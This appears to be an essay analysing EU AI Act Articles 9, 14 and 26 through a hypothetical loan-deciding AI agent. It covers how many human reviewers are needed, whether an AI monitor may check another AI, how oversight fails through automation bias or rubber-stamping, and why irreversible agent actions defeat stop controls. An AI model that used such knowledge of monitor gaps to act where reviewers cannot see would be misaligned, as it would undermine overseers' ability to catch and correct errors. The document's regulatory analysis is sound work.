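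Suppose the lender accepts at most 100 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications and requires that no group have more than twice the error rate of everyone else. With the comparison program, C makes 80 wrongful refusals, which meets the first criterion, but it fails the second because applicants with foreign payslips face an error rate of 4%, against 0.6% for everyone else. If the officer reviews C's refusals in this group and wrongful refusals there fall from 20 to 6, the group's error rate drops to 1.2%, just under twice the rate for everyone else. C then meets both criteria but can no longer refuse these applicants without the officer's review.

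With a maximum ratio of ten instead of two, C could have kept those decisions, but the lender would have had to explain in writing why one group could acceptably face ten times the risk of another. That requirement may restrain a cautious lender even though the law sets no threshold.

### How residual risk relates to human oversight

The Act requires human oversight separately from Article 9's risk management. Under Article 14(2) (European Commission, *Article 14*), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Article 9 is one of those requirements, which is puzzling at first, because any risk that remains after it is applied should already be acceptable.

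One explanation is that oversight helps to make the risk acceptable. Article 9(4) supports this, since it requires the provider to consider the combined effect of all the requirements in that section of the Act, including oversight. If C's risk is acceptable only because an officer reviews certain refusals, the lender cannot remove the officer without breaching Article 9(5). Alternatively, oversight could be a further safeguard against risks the provider has accepted or underestimated. A lender that had shown C's risk to be acceptable without any review would still have to make oversight possible, but would have no reason under Article 9 to have the officer check individual files.

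If the lender counts the officer as a safeguard, it needs evidence that the officer prevents errors. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's requirements into practical checks, which they divide into controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure performance. All seven of their checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system, so the lender could pass them even if the officer never caught a mistake. To measure how much risk the officer removes, the lender would have to run the same applications with and without the officer and compare the number of wrongful refusals.

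## What effective human oversight requires

Under Article 9, the lender needs the loan officer only if the officer's work makes the remaining risk acceptable. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, however few errors it makes. If any general requirement in the AI Act limits how many decisions the lender can hand to agent C, it is probably Article 14. Its effect depends largely on what "effectively" means, and on whether the duty to oversee falls on the company that builds the system or the one that uses it.

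### The text of Article 14

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not require providers to do the overseeing themselves.

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the more C does by itself, the more oversight it needs. The provider must use at least one of two kinds of measure. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen on which the officer can hold back a letter. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having an officer read certain refusals.

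Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission there are five points, which would apply to C roughly as follows:

- Understand and monitor: the officer knows that subsystem A misreads some payslips, and can notice when refusals suddenly rise among one employer's staff.
- Stay aware of over-reliance: the officer keeps automation bias in mind.
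- Interpret: the officer can tell what a score means and which figures produced it.
- Override: the officer can decide not to use C for a particular application, or can disregard or reverse its refusal.
- Stop: the officer can halt C with a stop button or something similar, and C comes to rest in a safe state.

For the applicant whose income A read as €320, the officer's ability to interpret A's output matters at least as much as the ability to override it. If the screen shows only a poor score, the officer could reverse the refusal but has no reason to, because nothing looks wrong. If the screen showed the extracted income next to an image of the payslip, the officer could see that A had misread it.

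The provider has to enable all five only "as appropriate and proportionate". Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, distinguishes the two terms in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. He takes "proportionate" to concern how intensive the oversight must be, so that someone might check a low-risk system only at intervals, and "appropriate" to concern which kinds of measures are needed. If a system's effects are easy to undo, for example, the overseer may not need the option of deciding beforehand not to use it. Wojdyło warns against using appropriateness as an excuse to leave out measures listed in the law.

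The qualification appears in paragraph 4 but not in paragraph 1. A provider may therefore weaken individual abilities, but people must still be able to oversee the resulting system effectively.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The lender must use the system according to the provider's instructions (26(1)) and monitor it on the basis of those instructions (26(5)). It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (26(2)).

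An officer who needs a sales manager's permission to reverse a refusal lacks authority. The article does not define "support", but it plausibly includes time, so an officer who has to check thousands of files in a six-hour day would lack support.

Under Article 26(5), the lender must also suspend C and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that C may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. Documentation does not remove this duty. But like NIST's advice to cease deployment, the duty depends on the danger, not on how many decisions C makes.

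Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, if those rules apply to them. This provision refers only to monitoring, so a bank would presumably still have to appoint an overseer and suspend a dangerous system.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Lawyers and engineers often describe human oversight with three terms, which Wojdyło takes from the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. A human in the loop takes an active part in the process, which cannot finish without that person. A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs by itself and can step in. A human in command supervises the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it, without necessarily following individual cases.

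*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If C's refusal letters need the officer's approval, none go out while the officer is ill. If C instead sends each letter unless the officer objects within ten minutes, they all go out. The two arrangements might look almost the same on the officer's screen.

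Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each AI decision before it takes effect. The exception is Article 14(5), under which two people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux classify the oversight that the law requires as "on the loop", meaning that a person monitors the system and can intervene, with the further condition that the person must be prepared and able to do so effectively, which takes more than having a switch.

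Wojdyło similarly would always have a human in command, and normally one on the loop as well. He thinks a human in command might satisfy the stop-button requirement, since someone who follows only general trends can still halt a faulty system. But Article 14(4)(d) requires the ability to override "in any particular situation", and someone who sees only trends may never learn that such a situation has arisen.

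According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot exempt a system from the high-risk rules simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. C would therefore remain a high-risk system even if the lender chose to require the officer's approval for every refusal.

### The capability reading

On the capability reading, the lender may automate every loan decision as long as a person is able to intervene. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI errors, Bauer (2026) holds that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. The economist Johannes Walter, interviewed by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise describes oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule.

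The wording supports this reading. People "can" oversee the system and "are enabled" to do certain things, but neither phrase requires them to do so in each case. Article 14(3) adjusts oversight to the level of autonomy, which would make little sense if the Act prohibited autonomous decisions. The point on over-reliance applies "in particular" to systems that inform people's decisions, so the article evidently also covers systems that do more than inform. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) shows that the legislators could require human confirmation when they wanted it.

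The European Commission also says in its draft guidelines that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use. Together these arguments make it very hard to claim that Article 14 reserves all high-risk decisions for people.

They do not show how much ability is enough. An officer who can open any one of 6,000 files cannot open all of them. Under the most generous version of the capability reading, being able to open any given file is enough. A stricter version also requires that the officer have a realistic chance of finding the files that need attention, which brings it close to the effectiveness reading.

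The ability to intervene is also hard to verify because, as Bauer points out, it leaves no trace in the system's output. An authority can see that the lender appointed and trained somebody, but this is weak evidence that the person could catch a bad refusal. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that compliance checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments in the many settings where people oversee AI take a lot of resources. An authority that used only a checklist might approve an officer who had never reversed a decision.

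### The effectiveness reading

On the effectiveness reading, "effectively" in Article 14(1) requires that oversight work in practice. Under this reading, if an AI system makes more decisions than people can follow, nobody can oversee it effectively, so it breaches the article even if it has an override button.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines effective human oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". Article 14(2) gives oversight a similar purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks.

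Another argument, from the article's structure, is that the words "when technically feasible" apply only to measures the provider builds into the system. Article 14(1) has no such exception. If neither built-in measures nor anything the deployer could do would make effective oversight possible, the system does not comply, and the provider cannot use technical difficulty as an excuse.

Wojdyło wants human oversight to be real, even though he expects that some systems built to process huge numbers of cases quickly will have to become less efficient. He thinks companies should adapt a system's design to the Act rather than relax the Act's requirements to suit the design.

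If this is right, Premise 2 of the argument that the rules set no limit is again in doubt. Effective oversight would become impossible beyond a certain volume of decisions, as reading every invoice does for the club treasurer.

But the effectiveness reading limits delegation less than it might seem to, because people can reduce harm without following every decision. Suppose a large employer redesigns its payslips and A starts to misread all of them. An analyst who rechecks a sample of files each week might discover this and prevent hundreds of wrongful refusals, while an officer who read the refusals one by one might miss the pattern. The analyst's work is effective oversight under the Dagstuhl definition. The reading therefore forbids only delegation that people cannot oversee by any method, and they may be able to oversee far more decisions than they can read.

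Effective oversight also depends on how heavily a system is used, and the deployer decides that, not the provider that designs the system. A software company might sell the same agent to a credit union with 50 applications a day and to a bank with 6,000. One officer is enough for the credit union but far too few for the bank. The company can argue that any deployer who hires enough people can oversee the agent effectively. But a system's intended purpose includes its conditions of use, so a provider that advertises its agent for 6,000 decisions a day with one overseer has to design it for that. If the bank simply hires too few people, the bank is at fault, but Article 14 is addressed to providers.

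### The deployer gap

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act largely fails to cover oversight by deployers, such as the bank. On its reading, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but deployers do not have to implement the measures. It argues that the duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and that the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires only passive observation, plus suspension when a risk arises. The only explicit oversight duty it finds for deployers is to use competent people.

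Wojdyło sets out the same problem before rejecting it. Article 26(2) could mean only that a deployer who has human oversight must choose qualified people to provide it. The legislators could have explicitly required deployers to ensure that people effectively oversee the system during use, but they did not. The special rule for biometric identification also suggests that human verification is otherwise optional.

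The surrounding provisions make this reading hard to accept in full. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must describe the human oversight measures. Under Article 26(1), the deployer must take measures to ensure that it follows those instructions. A lender that ignores an instruction to have an officer read every refusal is therefore not using the system as instructed. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The lender can choose how to implement the measures, but it would be odd if it could also choose not to implement them.

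Under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk AI systems "shall" assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The natural reading is that deployers must provide oversight. It would be strained to read the provision as only barring unqualified overseers, so that a deployer could comply by having no oversight at all.

The fundamental rights assessment that lenders must carry out is further evidence of a duty to oversee. Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the assessment to describe how the lender implements the oversight measures, "according to the instructions for use". A lender with no oversight could not truthfully provide that description. The lender must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the information if it changes.

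In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission also calls human oversight "a prerequisite for compliance". This statement carries limited weight because the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and has not yet issued its guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves.

The deployer-gap reading is therefore unconvincing if it means that a deployer may do without oversight altogether. A weaker version holds, because Article 26 does not set an amount of oversight and much depends on the provider's instructions. If they read "An officer checks the documents before every refusal", the lender must employ enough officers to do so, but if they read "Qualified staff should monitor performance", one officer with a chart of refusal rates may be enough. A software company that wants to sell to lenders has a reason to prefer the second wording, although Article 14(3)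 still requires its oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks.

In the case of C, the lender is also the provider and writes its own instructions, so it cannot blame a supplier if they are weak. It can rewrite them if it finds them too expensive to follow, but as the provider it must still be able to show that the new version allows effective oversight.

### Why agents strain the text

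Gardhouse and colleagues also object that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. It assumes that people can make sense of the system's behaviour in real time, and that they can halt or reverse what it does. A conventional scoring model such as B produces a number and waits. C takes a series of actions, and each of the following features makes it harder to oversee:

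- Speed. C might finish a day's applications before the officer has finished the first file. By the time a person understands what has gone wrong, the letters have gone out.
- Subagents. C might start one subagent to query a credit register and another to verify the applicant's employer. If the second one confuses two firms with similar names, the officer sees only C's final letter, which may not mention the employer at all.
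- Irreversible actions. The officer can reverse an entry in the lender's database, but cannot unsend an email or simply take back a loan that the applicant has already spent.
- No safe state. When someone presses the stop button on a circular saw, the blade stops. When the officer halts C halfway through a batch, it may have paid out loans that it has not yet recorded, and a subagent may still be running.

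Automatic shutdown only partly solves the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that somebody has to specify in advance which events trigger it, and agents often work in situations nobody anticipated. Rolling the system back to an earlier state works only if there is a clearly defined safe state to return to.

Irreversible actions conflict most sharply with the text. On one interpretation of Article 14(4)(d), every high-risk system must allow a person to disregard, override or reverse its output. Wojdyło points out in *In Principle* that this would ban systems with irreversible outputs, including many used in critical infrastructure. He thinks the paragraph is satisfied if a person can either undo the output or decide beforehand not to use the system in that case. On his reading, a person must examine each case before an irreversible output takes effect.

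His example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student cannot sit the exam again, so a person should review every removal beforehand and have enough time to do it. On this interpretation, Article 14 does limit delegation, because the system may flag any number of students but remove only as many as people have had time to review.

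Whether this limit applies to C depends on what counts as irreversible. The lender can reverse a refusal, but an applicant who needed the loan for a deposit on a flat may by then have lost the flat to somebody else. Article 14 does not specify how far down the chain of consequences to look.

Some of these problems have engineering solutions. The Act's preamble (as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for systems that respond to the human operator and, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override. The lender could hold all of C's letters and payments until five o'clock. If the officer stopped C at noon, none of that day's letters or payments would have gone out, and applicants would wait a few extra hours at most.

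*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) suggests moving much of the human work to before the agent acts. In its example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving each message would save the leader little work, but checking overall patterns occasionally could be too late to stop the agent from sending a confidential result to a journalist. The paper therefore proposes that the leader write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules. It argues that this approach is compatible with Article 14.

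For the lender, one such rule might require C to send a file to the officer whenever the extracted income is less than half the salary payments in the bank statement. That rule would have caught the missing zero. But Baum and Laux acknowledge that rules set in advance shape the process and do not correct an individual decision. The power to override in a particular situation must come from the handover conditions, which cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Advance rules alone probably cannot satisfy Article 14, which is consistent with the view of Baum and colleagues that they should complement intervention, not replace it.

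*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) more strictly concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. If so, the lender could not use such an agent even for one loan a day, because the limit would depend on the type of agent, regardless of its share of the decisions.

### How many reviewers the lender would need

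Suppose the lender has grown and C now makes 6,000 loan decisions a day. A reviewer needs five minutes for a file and has six working hours a day for reviewing. (All the figures are illustrative.) The number of reviewers is

R = N × s × t / (60 × h),

where N is the number of decisions a day, s the share that people review, t the minutes per file and h the hours per reviewer. If people review everything, s is 1, and R is 6,000 × 5 / (60 × 6), or about 83.

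At the error rates from the earlier example, C working alone refuses 1,800 of the 6,000 applicants, 72 of them wrongly. Twenty-four of those errors occur because A misread a document. If reviewers who read every refusal catch the same share of errors as before, despite now having half as much time, they would stop 45 of the 72.

| What people review before letters go out | Files a day | Reviewers | Wrongful refusals stopped | Capability reading | Effectiveness reading |
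|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 6,000 | 83 | 45 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Every refusal | 1,800 | 25 | 45 | Satisfied | Probably satisfied |
| Files that a program flags (5%) | 300 | 4 | 24 or more | Satisfied if staff can reverse any other decision | Depends on the errors that escape the flags |
| A random sample (2%) | 120 | 2 | About 1 | Satisfied on the same condition | Doubtful |
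| Nothing, but one person watches refusal rates and has an off switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not satisfied unless that person can also reverse single decisions | Very doubtful |

Reviewing every decision instead of only the refusals takes 58 more reviewers and prevents no additional wrongful refusals, since there are none among the approvals. The extra reviewers could only find loans that C should not have approved. Those loans matter too, because a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off than someone who was refused.

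Exception review, in which people read only flagged files, is by far the cheapest way to stop errors that someone has foreseen. The program that compares payslips with bank statements finds all 24 misreadings, and four people can deal with the flagged files with a little overtime. But if A makes a new kind of mistake that no flag covers, these reviewers will never see it.

Random sampling, by contrast, does almost nothing for today's applicants but can reveal that something has changed. If reviewers recognise every error in the files they read, a 2% sample normally turns up about 7 wrongful refusals in a five-day week. If C's error rate doubles, the sample turns up about 14. Chance alone can easily move the weekly figure by 3, so the lender might need the whole week to be fairly confident that something was wrong. By then C would have wrongly refused 360 more people than usual. If the lender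 drew all 120 files from the refusals, its reviewers would see about 10 errors a day instead of the usual 5 and could raise the alarm after about two days.

The lender would need about six reviewers to combine flags and sampling. Wojdyło would probably accept this for decisions that the lender can reverse. He considers it permissible to review only selected results afterwards, such as those that people have challenged, and recommends periodic tests of other results. If a refusal counts as irreversible, however, his interpretation requires someone to examine each refusal before it takes effect, and the lender would again need 25 reviewers.

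Under the strong version of the deployer-gap reading, a lender that bought C from a software company could choose any row of the table or have no oversight at all. Under the weaker version, it must provide at least the review that the instructions specify. Ten reviewers can handle 2,400 applications a day if the instructions require a check of every refusal, or 14,400 if they require a check of flagged files only. Cutting each review from five minutes to one would raise either figure fivefold, but a reviewer can hardly compare a payslip with a bank statement in a minute.

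## Whether oversight can itself be assigned to AI

Employing twenty-five people to read refusals all day is expensive, so the lender's engineers might suggest adding a fourth AI subsystem, D, to judge whether agent C decided each file correctly. D would need only seconds per file. If D counted as human oversight, the lender could delegate every loan decision to C and all the checking to D, and Article 14 would hardly limit delegation.

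### What "natural persons" rules out

The overseers are natural persons in the European Commission's text of Article 26(2) and throughout Article 14. The lender therefore cannot appoint D, which is software, as the overseer, however accurate D is.

The proportionality clause in Article 14(4) does not allow a provider to replace the human overseers with a machine, because it qualifies only what the overseers can do.

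Other provisions do not rule out using software for oversight. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system without specifying that a person must do it. The Act therefore reserves the role of overseer for people, but not every task that oversight involves. Remy Wehrung suggests something similar in a comment on Thokozile Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a forum post on a Commission website.

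Whether D is acceptable depends on what it does:

| What D does | Does it satisfy Articles 14 and 26? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Picks files for a person to review | It can, because people still oversee C | How many errors D may miss |
| Blocks actions under rules that people wrote | It can help, if people are also able to intervene | Whether writing rules counts as overriding "in any particular situation" |
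| Reviews and decides with no person involved | No, the lender must still assign people | How far those people may rely on D's results |

Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements in 2026, and these could fill some of the gaps.

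### D picks the files that people read

Suppose D reads all 1,800 refusals a day and flags the 300 that look most doubtful, including 60 of the 72 wrongful ones. If four reviewers read those 300 files and catch five in eight of the wrongful refusals, as the team of 25 did, they stop about 38 a day. The team of 25 stopped 45, so the lender keeps most of the benefit with about a sixth of the staff.

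This arrangement fits Article 14 well because a human on the loop, as Baum and Laux describe the role, does not have to take part in every decision.

However, 12 wrongful refusals a day never reach a reviewer, and a worse filter would miss more. The lender can estimate the number by having two more people read a random 120 of the 1,500 refusals that D does not flag each day. The sample contains an average of about one wrongful refusal a day. If the average rises to three, D is probably missing about 38 a day. Without such a sample, the lender could hardly show that anyone was effectively overseeing the unflagged refusals.

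### D blocks actions under rules people wrote

D could also apply fixed rules, such as blocking a refusal letter when the income that subsystem A extracted is far below the salary payments in the bank statement. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, lists such built-in constraints together with responsiveness to the human operator and competent overseers, so the lender cannot use the constraints in place of people.

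Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission, which software can enforce by blocking disallowed actions, from authority, which requires the right person to exercise informed judgement over a consequential action before it happens. If D blocks the refusal of the applicant whose €3,200 became €320, it prevents a wrong decision, but somebody must still check the payslip and decide the application correctly.

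In their view, the Act requires this judgement before an action only where the provider's risk management shows that the residual risk would otherwise be unacceptable. One of their examples is a credit score close to the cut-off, which calls for closer oversight because the result is more likely to be wrong.

They also suggest that the software hold back only the steps that depend on the blocked action, so that these pauses do not stop all work. While the loan officer examines the payslip, C could keep verifying the applicant's employer but could not send the letter.

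### D reviews and decides alone

Suppose D reverses C's refusal whenever their results differ, and no person sees the file. Article 14 does not forbid making decisions this way. The second check could also help the lender comply with Article 9, because cutting wrongful refusals from 72 to 30 a day reduces the residual risk. But D's check is part of the automated process, not human oversight, so people must still be able to oversee C and D together.

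D could also record what C did and what the officer saw. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a structured supervisory record can be evidence of Article 14 oversight but does not by itself fulfil the duty. In the discussion of Phiri's post, Mototsugu Shiraki similarly says that AI monitoring can verify that a person performed an oversight step but cannot supply the reasons for that person's decision if nobody recorded them.

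In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), also rejects complete automation. An organisation may transfer control to an AI system for efficiency, but the transfer "cannot be total", and a human must be present at some point in the process.

Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for agents that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting individuals. The lender's process arguably does all three, since it reads documents from strangers, handles their financial data and refuses them loans. Adding D would not satisfy the rule, because the rule calls for oversight by a human.

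### Human judgement before the agent acts

In the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, the rules and values that a person writes down before the agent acts form a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content. For C, it might include:

- Purposes: decide applications within a day, and don't refuse people who can repay.
- Boundaries: C may query the credit register but may not contact an applicant's employer without consent.
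- Considerations: a recent career break should count for less than a long record of missed payments.
- Escalation triggers: hand the file to an officer if the income figures disagree.

Inspecting the agent's work afterwards can reveal problems that no single decision shows. In the paper's example, a research leader's agent declines some meetings, each for a sensible reason, but over a week it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and can then change the agenda. The lender might also discover that C refuses an unusual number of people with foreign payslips.

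To connect this approach with Article 14(4), Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology:

- Inspectability: people can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, including across many cases. This corresponds to point (a), understanding and monitoring the system.
- Articulability: people can express the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions, and the technology preserves that structure. This supports point (c), interpreting the output.
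- Modifiability: changes to the agenda reach the agent quickly and reliably. Together with automatic alarms and handovers, this supports points (d) and (e), overriding and stopping the system.

The match is closest for point (a). For point (c), the officer may know which considerations C was supposed to weigh without knowing that a misread payslip produced the refusal. For point (d), the officer still needs the handovers.

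The mapping omits point (b), awareness of over-reliance, even though people could easily come to trust an agenda that has worked for months. Baum and colleagues do warn elsewhere in the paper that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control.

By default, they have the deployer's side write the agenda, which could fall under Article 26. They leave open whether writing it might count as a substantial modification of the system and so turn a deployer into a provider. They also assume that a single human, not an institution, is in charge. To use their account, the lender would probably have to make a particular person, perhaps the head of lending, responsible for the agenda.

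### A policy engine that pauses for approval

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe software that could carry out such handovers. Their "policy engine" stands between the agent and its tools. Before each action, it evaluates a set of policies, using the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes and a shared record covering the organisation's other agents. Each policy returns a number π between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would violate it. The engine combines them as

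v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

which is the probability that the action violates at least one policy, provided the violations are independent. The engine can then let the action pass, block it and end the task, or "steer" the agent, for instance by pausing it until a person approves. The organisation sets the thresholds.

Suppose C proposes to send a refusal letter, but the payslip and bank statement show different incomes. One policy returns 1 if the figures differ and no person has approved the letter. Two other policies return 0.1 and 0.2. The combined score is 1 − 0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, and the lender has set the engine to pause C and call the officer when the score is this high. If A has dropped a zero, the officer corrects the income and C starts again. If the applicant does earn less now, the officer approves the letter. This approval becomes part of C's path, so the first policy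 returns 0 and the combined score falls to 1 − 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the lender's threshold for a pause is 0.5, C then sends the letter.

Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same result. They would still let one agent judge another, but they treat the verdict as one more step in the path. D could therefore assess a refusal, but a fixed rule written by people would determine what happened next.

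The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine, and they acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores currently indicate severity and are not calibrated probabilities, so a real score of 0.28 would not yet mean a 28% chance of a violation.

They object to sending every action to a human reviewer, which they say "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". If C takes 20 actions per application, 6,000 applications a day produce 120,000 actions. If each review takes 30 seconds, the lender would need 167 reviewers, who would spend most of their time approving routine database queries.

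Kaptein and colleagues may concede too much about the letter of the law. Article 14(1) contains the word "effectively", and Baum and Laux point out that a person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight.

AESIA takes a stricter view of human approval. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action even when there are many, although it admits that high volumes often make this impossible. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, an official checks the amount for every family.

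The disagreement shrinks if the lender counts decisions instead of actions. Its 25 reviewers can then read every refusal before the letter goes out, and they don't have to approve each of C's queries to the credit register.

### The regress objection

If C needs an overseer because it makes mistakes, D presumably needs one too, and so would any subsystem that watched D. In a comment on Henri Sirkkavaara's *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), another post on the Commission's forum, Wehrung makes the related objection that black-box oversight tools "displace opacity from the model to the supervisory layer". A lender that cannot explain why C refused an applicant gains little from D's agreement if it cannot explain why D agreed.

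The usual reply is that people cannot follow agents at this scale without help. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for supervising agents, compares such supervision to fraud detection, in which a bank scores every transaction automatically and sends a small share to its staff. His answer to the worry about black boxes is to publish the supervising software.

This is a good argument for using D as a filter, but not for letting D make the final decision. In fraud detection, people make the final decisions, and customers complain when the software misses something. Publishing D's code would help outsiders inspect it, but would not give a person authority over its decisions.

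The regress stops when somebody can check D without relying on D. They can do this by reviewing the random sample of unflagged refusals. AESIA's "forced error" mode has a system make deliberate mistakes in a test environment to check whether its human overseers notice them. The lender could also adapt this mode to check whether D notices them.

D must also have access to information that C lacks. If D relies on the monthly income of €320 that A extracted, it will reject the loan too, even if A misread the payslip. D has to read the payslip itself, preferably with different software from A's.

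Even if the lender does all this, Article 14 still requires some human work, but that work need not grow in proportion to the number of decisions C makes. A random sample of 120 unflagged refusals can be used to estimate their error rate about as precisely when there are 15,000 of them as when there are 1,500. The number of flagged files would grow, unless D became better at choosing them. With good AI tools, the lender could therefore delegate far more decisions per reviewer, except where a person must judge each decision before it takes effect.

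Baum and colleagues think organisations should defer using a high-risk agent until the technology allows people to oversee it effectively. They leave open whether Article 14 would require this delay in a given case.

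## Whether human overseers catch errors in practice

Software can do much of the checking, but Article 14 still puts people in charge of it. This limits delegation in practice only if those people change outcomes. If the loan officer confirms whatever agent C proposes, C decides every application, even if the officer signs the letter.

Overseers can follow a system when it is wrong (automation bias) or overrule it when it is right (algorithm aversion). An officer who tossed a coin to decide whether to reverse each of C's refusals would stop about half of the wrongful ones, but would also grant about half of the loans that C correctly refused. How often people overrule a system therefore reveals little about whether they catch its errors, since catching them means overruling the system more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

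### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment that closely resembles the lender's situation (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of their work, and decided how much of a small loan to pay back.

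The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided without AI, a third saw the fair AI's recommendations and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

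The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women instead, and their choices also shifted against Italians.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fairly describes how seldom they took the advice, but the biased advice still changed whom they picked.

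No group in the experiment let the AI choose alone, so the results cannot show how much of its discrimination the professionals removed. They probably removed some, simply because they ignored so many of its recommendations. But they also ignored its good advice, and earned no more with an AI than without one.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right.

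### Experiments with language models

The professionals in that study saw a table of grades. A language model can also give reasons for its answers, and people in later experiments often accepted those answers.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, simulated a hiring AI with various degrees of racial bias. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people used it to choose candidates for 16 different jobs. They picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but mirrored the preferences of a biased AI. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on bias in language models, they chose the candidates the biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time.

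The study's design made the AI's advice easy to follow. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that participants chose three of five candidates, four of whom were qualified and had equal credentials. Participants could use the AI to break a tie without choosing a less qualified candidate, and no single choice looked wrong. The discrimination was visible only across many choices, and an overseer at the lender would also have to compare many decisions to find it.

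A wrong answer to a factual question should be easier to catch. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with American psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend and told the students that their adviser might not always be correct.

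One of the experiments involved 420 students. Half of them had a conversation with the model, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. The model was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. For the fifth, the researchers picked a question that the student had already answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer.

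When students learned the true answer after each conversation, they took the model's record into account. A model that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had been wrong four times. Students who did not learn the true answers showed no such adjustment. The reliable model persuaded 38% of them and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

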